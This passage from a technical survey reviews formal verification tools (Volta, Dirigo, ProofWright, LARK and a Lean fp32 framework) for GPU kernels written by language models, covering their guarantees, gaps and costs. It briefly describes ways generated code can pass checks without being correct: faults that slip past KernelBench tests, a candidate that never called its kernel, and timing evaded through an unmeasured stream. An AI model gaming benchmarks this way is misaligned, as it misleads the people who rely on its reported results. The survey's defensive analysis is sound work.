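is always zero, where the p's and h's are polynomials in the inputs and no two exponents differ only by a constant. Driscoll and colleagues prove that this happens only if every p is zero. For a single variable, they divide the sum by its fastest-growing exponential. As the variable grows, all the other terms shrink to zero, so the polynomial that remains must also approach zero, which only the zero polynomial does. Repeating the argument removes the other terms one by one. Volta therefore only needs to collect the coefficients and check that they cancel.

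Volta is sound: if it accepts two kernels as equivalent, they compute the same function over the real numbers in every thread order. It is also complete for a defined class of kernels, so if it finds two of them unequal, they differ on some real-valued input. In this class, the number of threads, the array sizes, the memory addresses and the path through the code cannot depend on the input values, which excludes sorting kernels. The completeness proof covers addition, multiplication and exponentials with polynomial exponents. Volta simplifies maximums by separate rules. It does not support square roots, so it cannot compare RMSNorm kernels.

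Volta verified six optimized matrix multiplications from a well-known tutorial, three FlashAttention kernels and three matrix multiplications written by Claude Code. In an NVIDIA tutorial on sums, it accepted the early versions and found races in the last three, which assume that the 32 threads of a warp execute in lockstep. NVIDIA no longer guarantees this. Every comparison took less than three minutes.

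Volta also verified the final fp16 convolution from the Stanford search, in 46 seconds. The kernel converts fp32 inputs to fp16, but Volta treats such conversions as leaving the number unchanged, so its formulas don't include the loss of precision. Despite the proof of equivalence, the kernel would probably fail KernelBench's fp32 tolerance of 1e-4.

Volta also leaves a gap by checking only the first block of threads and assuming that the others behave the same way. In the Stanford kernel, each block covers up to 128 of the 302,500 output positions, so the last of the 2,364 blocks has only 36 positions to fill. Volta would miss a fault in the code that handles this incomplete block. Checking every block in turn would take about 30 hours at the same speed, but checking only the first and last would add less than a minute to the current check.

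### Dirigo: one output, every input

Biberstein and colleagues found the 600 faulty kernels in Sakana's archive with a tool called Dirigo. A test fixes the input and examines every output. Dirigo fixes one output position and considers every possible input, then moves on to the next position. It works on whole programs that mix PyTorch operations with CUDA kernels, in four steps:

1. Dirigo runs the reference and the candidate, and records every PyTorch operation and kernel launch. It repeats this with different inputs to confirm that the sequence of operations does not depend on their values.
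2. It runs each kernel on symbols, using a symbol for the thread's position too. One symbolic run can then represent millions of threads, and it splits only where the code treats some threads differently.
3. It picks an output position and works backwards to a formula in terms of the inputs. For the kernel that added only half of its minima, one formula contains 64 minima and the other 32.
4. It asks Z3, an automatic solver, for an input on which the two formulas differ. If Z3 finds one, Dirigo runs both programs on it and reports a fault only if their outputs clearly differ.

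The approach depends on what Biberstein and colleagues call the Output-Space Hypothesis, which is that a fault may need very unusual inputs to appear, but for those inputs it usually affects many outputs. Of the 226 wrong computations that Dirigo found, 218 showed up at the first position it checked. This evidence is somewhat biased toward the hypothesis, because a search limited to four minutes is more likely to find widespread faults than ones that affect few outputs. The least widespread fault it found affected about 0.1% of positions and showed up only at the 1,289th position checked.

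The other 374 of the 600 kernels break CUDA's rules, for example through races or reads outside an array. Some may still return the right values on current hardware. The 226 confirmed wrong computations make up 3.2% of the 6,988 kernels. NVIDIA's Compute Sanitizer flagged 295 of the 600, but only 3 of the 226.

Of the remaining kernels, 3,341 were correct at every position Dirigo checked, 1,175 timed out and 1,872 used features that Dirigo does not support. Dirigo can report a kernel as correct after checking as few as five positions, so this result is usually not a proof. With more time, it checked every output of 1,646 programs, which proves equivalence for the tested shape. Checking every output of the other programs would take up to seven years on 40 processor threads.

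Dirigo also treats floating-point numbers as real numbers. In this study, it accepted the fast versions of CUDA's mathematical functions and a common approximation of GELU as exact, so it could not find precision faults.

### ProofWright: annotations written by agents

An automatic solver can fail to verify a long loop that a person would handle by induction. An alternative is to write the kernel and its proof together. Martínez and others built Kuiper, a programming framework for doing this, and Biberstein and colleagues note that Kuiper already has versions of KernelBench's Level 1 kernels. This approach does not help with a kernel that a language model has already written in CUDA.

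Chatterjee and colleagues published ProofWright, a system for verifying such kernels, in November 2025. A language model adds annotations to the CUDA code that state which memory locations each thread may read or write. VerCors, a verifier for parallel programs, tries to prove that every access stays inside its array and that no two threads conflict. Several threads may share permission to read a location, but a thread needs sole permission to write to it, which rules out races. To prove what the kernel computes, a language model translates the kernel into Rocq, another proof assistant, and writes a proof that the translation matches a specification derived from the PyTorch program.

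The safety proof covers every input and thread order that the annotations allow. If the model adds conditions that real calls violate, a valid proof can be useless. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, 2026) also criticizes the translation into Rocq, because a language model produces it and nothing verifies that it matches the kernel.

*LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) reports that ProofWright can prove equivalence only for elementwise kernels in which each thread computes one output. For softmax or matrix multiplication, ProofWright can therefore show that the memory accesses are safe but not that the answer is right. The paper adds that ProofWright relies on people to prepare each kernel and check the model's annotations.

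### LARK: proofs in Lean 4

LARK, from November 2026, also uses agents to write proofs, but it settles most of what people have to trust before it receives any kernel. Zhang, Nie and colleagues wrote a model of a GPU in Lean 4, a proof assistant, and defined what each supported instruction does. They tested these definitions against real hardware on random numbers and found that they had mistakenly used e^x to define an instruction that approximates 2^x.

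LARK accepts kernels in PTX, CUDA and AMD's HIP language, together with the PyTorch module that defines the task. It then works as follows:

1. A fixed program translates the kernel into Lean. Another program turns the result back into code, which has to match the original byte for byte.
2. LARK proves that the kernel has no races. Between two barriers, no thread may write to a location that another thread reads or writes.
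3. An agent regroups the long list of instructions into loops and larger steps, then proves that the regrouped version does the same as the original.
4. An agent proves that the regrouped version computes the PyTorch function over the real numbers.

Lean checks each proof and sends any errors back to the agent. The statement to be proved comes from the task's list of arguments, so an agent cannot replace it with an easier one. However, agents helped write the Lean version of the PyTorch module, which no proof covers. Zhang, Nie and colleagues instead tested it against PyTorch on random inputs.

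LARK was evaluated on generated kernels for KernelCraft, a benchmark with its own difficulty levels. GLM 5.3 proved 10 of the 12 Level 1 kernels correct in both PTX and HIP, and 9 in CUDA. Two weaker models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, proved only the three elementwise kernels. Opus 5.5 proved all five Level 2 kernels, which fuse several operations, while GLM 5.3 proved one. Every failure occurred because the model ran out of attempts or money, and none showed that the kernel was wrong. If a benchmark rejected every kernel without a proof, its scores would partly measure how well the model writing the proofs can prove kernels correct.

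The researchers also planted 42 faults in verified kernels, including missing barriers, and LARK certified none of the faulty versions.

LARK then verified nine of ten production kernels from libraries such as vLLM, SGLang and FlashInfer. But the proofs apply to rewritten versions, and in eight of the nine the rewriting changed what the kernel does. In several, it replaced 64-bit indices with 32-bit ones. In a vLLM matrix multiplication for 4-bit weights, it removed the step that unpacks the weights, so LARK verified a kernel for fp16 weights. The library versions could still have faults in the parts that were changed.

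The tenth kernel, a softmax from the llm.c library, has a data race that nobody had reported. In its last pass, a thread can read an output element while another thread is writing it. The kernel discards the value it read, so the output was still correct for the tested shapes. LARK rejects kernels with data races, even harmless ones. After a one-line change removed the race, the kernel passed.

LARK does not support atomic additions or the asynchronous instructions that many fast kernels use on recent NVIDIA chips. It also does not support bf16 or 8-bit formats, which are the main formats of most operators in Yang and colleagues' production data. Its GPU model has unlimited memory, so a proof does not rule out writes beyond the arrays the program allocated.

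### Proofs over floating-point values

In October 2026, Browne and colleagues presented a framework that proves kernels equal to their references over fp32 values, including rounding, infinities and NaNs. Fixed translators convert the PyTorch reference and a limited range of CUDA code into Lean. They turn the parallel kernel into a sequential program, assuming that the kernel has no races. An automatic solver then tries to prove that this program matches the reference, and the framework accepts the solver's answers without checking them. If the solver fails, an agent can write the proof in Lean. VerCors separately checks the original kernel for races and unsafe memory accesses, using annotations from the model that wrote the kernel.

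Functions such as the exponential are difficult because the floating-point standard does not fix how they round. Browne and colleagues represent each one as an unknown function, using the same symbol in the kernel and the reference. For the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), both programs apply the unknown function to −x, add 1 and take the reciprocal, so their results match whatever the function returns. The proof applies to real runs only if PyTorch's exponential and the kernel's return the same bits. They do if both programs call the same library routine on the same GPU, but they may not if the reference runs on a CPU.

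The researchers tried 30 KernelBench problems, with up to five valid attempts at each. The table shows how many problems each model solved.

| Model | Equivalence proved in Lean | Safety proved in VerCors | Both for the same kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30 | 23 | 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18 | 23 | 11 |

For eight problems, Opus 5 proved a kernel equivalent to its reference but never produced one that passed both the equivalence and safety checks. Without a safety proof, an equivalence proof depends on the unproved assumption that the threads do not conflict. A safe kernel can also fail the safety check. VerCors rejected one safe matrix multiplication, then accepted the same code after Opus 5 stated the array sizes and repeated them inside the loops.

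The equivalence proofs exposed three kinds of fault:

- **Negative zero.** Floating-point numbers include both 0 and −0. A kernel by Opus 5 applied ReLU by replacing numbers less than 0, so it returned −0 unchanged, while the reference returns 0.
- **Lost NaNs.** GPT-5.6 Terra's softmax used CUDA's standard maximum function, which drops NaNs that the reference keeps. The model repeated this mistake in all five attempts.
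- **A fast exponential.** In a kernel for the activation function ELU, GPT-5.6 Terra used CUDA's less accurate exponential. The model switched to the ordinary one in the next round.

All three would almost certainly pass KernelBench's test, because its inputs contain no NaNs, it treats 0 and −0 as equal, and its tolerance is far larger than the fast exponential's error. They could also be proved equivalent to their references over the real numbers, which include neither NaN nor −0, because both exponentials would count as exact. In practice, the missing NaN can hide a failure during training, but −0 rarely matters, and some benchmarks would permit the fast exponential.

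Requiring exact equality also excludes many good kernels. This framework treats the order of additions as part of the reference, so the tiled sum would fail for ordinary inputs as well as those that overflow. PyTorch's GPU libraries may add in yet another order, so a verified matrix multiplication might not return the same bits as PyTorch. Browne and colleagues were not trying to produce fast kernels, but developers who want speed will usually want to reorder sums.

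An ideal proof would guarantee a small rounding error for every input and any order of additions. Driscoll and colleagues doubt that this is useful for GPU kernels, because contrived inputs can make the worst-case error enormous. For now, it is more practical to prove the formula correct over the real numbers and then apply a calculated rounding bound to the test inputs.

### Cost and remaining gaps

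Volta and Dirigo are fast enough to use during development. Volta's comparisons took less than three minutes, and Dirigo found 97.3% of its 600 faulty kernels within two minutes. Browne and colleagues' runs with Opus 5 took about nine hours on a single workstation for 30 problems, or about 18 minutes per problem.

LARK costs more. With GLM 5.3, it cost about $73 for each Level 1 kernel proved in PTX or CUDA, and a run on a Level 2 kernel could cost up to $200. A developer might pay this for a kernel that will run on thousands of GPUs, but probably not for every candidate in a search. Supporting a new language also takes work. Adding CUDA to the PTX version took up to 39 person-days.

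| Method | What a successful check covers | Arithmetic | Faults left to testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volta | All inputs and thread orders for the first block, in one shape | Real numbers | Other blocks, rounding, overflow, NaN |
| Dirigo | All inputs for each output position checked, in one shape | Real numbers | Unchecked positions, rounding, overflow, NaN |
| ProofWright | Safe memory use, plus equivalence for simple elementwise kernels | Real numbers or integers | Wrong results in other kernels, rounding, overflow, NaN |
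| LARK | All inputs, blocks and thread orders, in one shape | Real numbers | Writes outside allocated memory, rounding, overflow, NaN |
| Browne and colleagues | All fp32 inputs, provided that the kernel has no races | fp32, with unknown exponentials | Races if VerCors fails, differences between exponentials |

The tiled-sum proof covers every size, but LARK's proofs fix the array dimensions, so a kernel that has to handle other shapes needs either a new proof for each one or tests at those sizes. This limit matters less for KernelBench, which fixes the shape, than for a language model, where the number of tokens changes with every request.

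A real-number proof still reduces what needs testing. For the shape it covers, it rules out wrong indices, missing operations and shortcuts that work only for certain values. Testing can then focus on large values, long sums and non-finite inputs, and a memory checker can look for out-of-bounds accesses.

Proofs about a kernel also leave the surrounding program unchecked. The MobileNetV1 candidate that Li, Song and colleagues examined never called its custom kernel, so a valid proof of that kernel would not have shown that the program's output was correct. Dirigo avoids this problem because it records the operations the program actually runs. None of the five methods checks the reported speed. A correct kernel can run on a stream that the timer does not measure, so a benchmark needs a secure harness even if it requires a proof for every entry.
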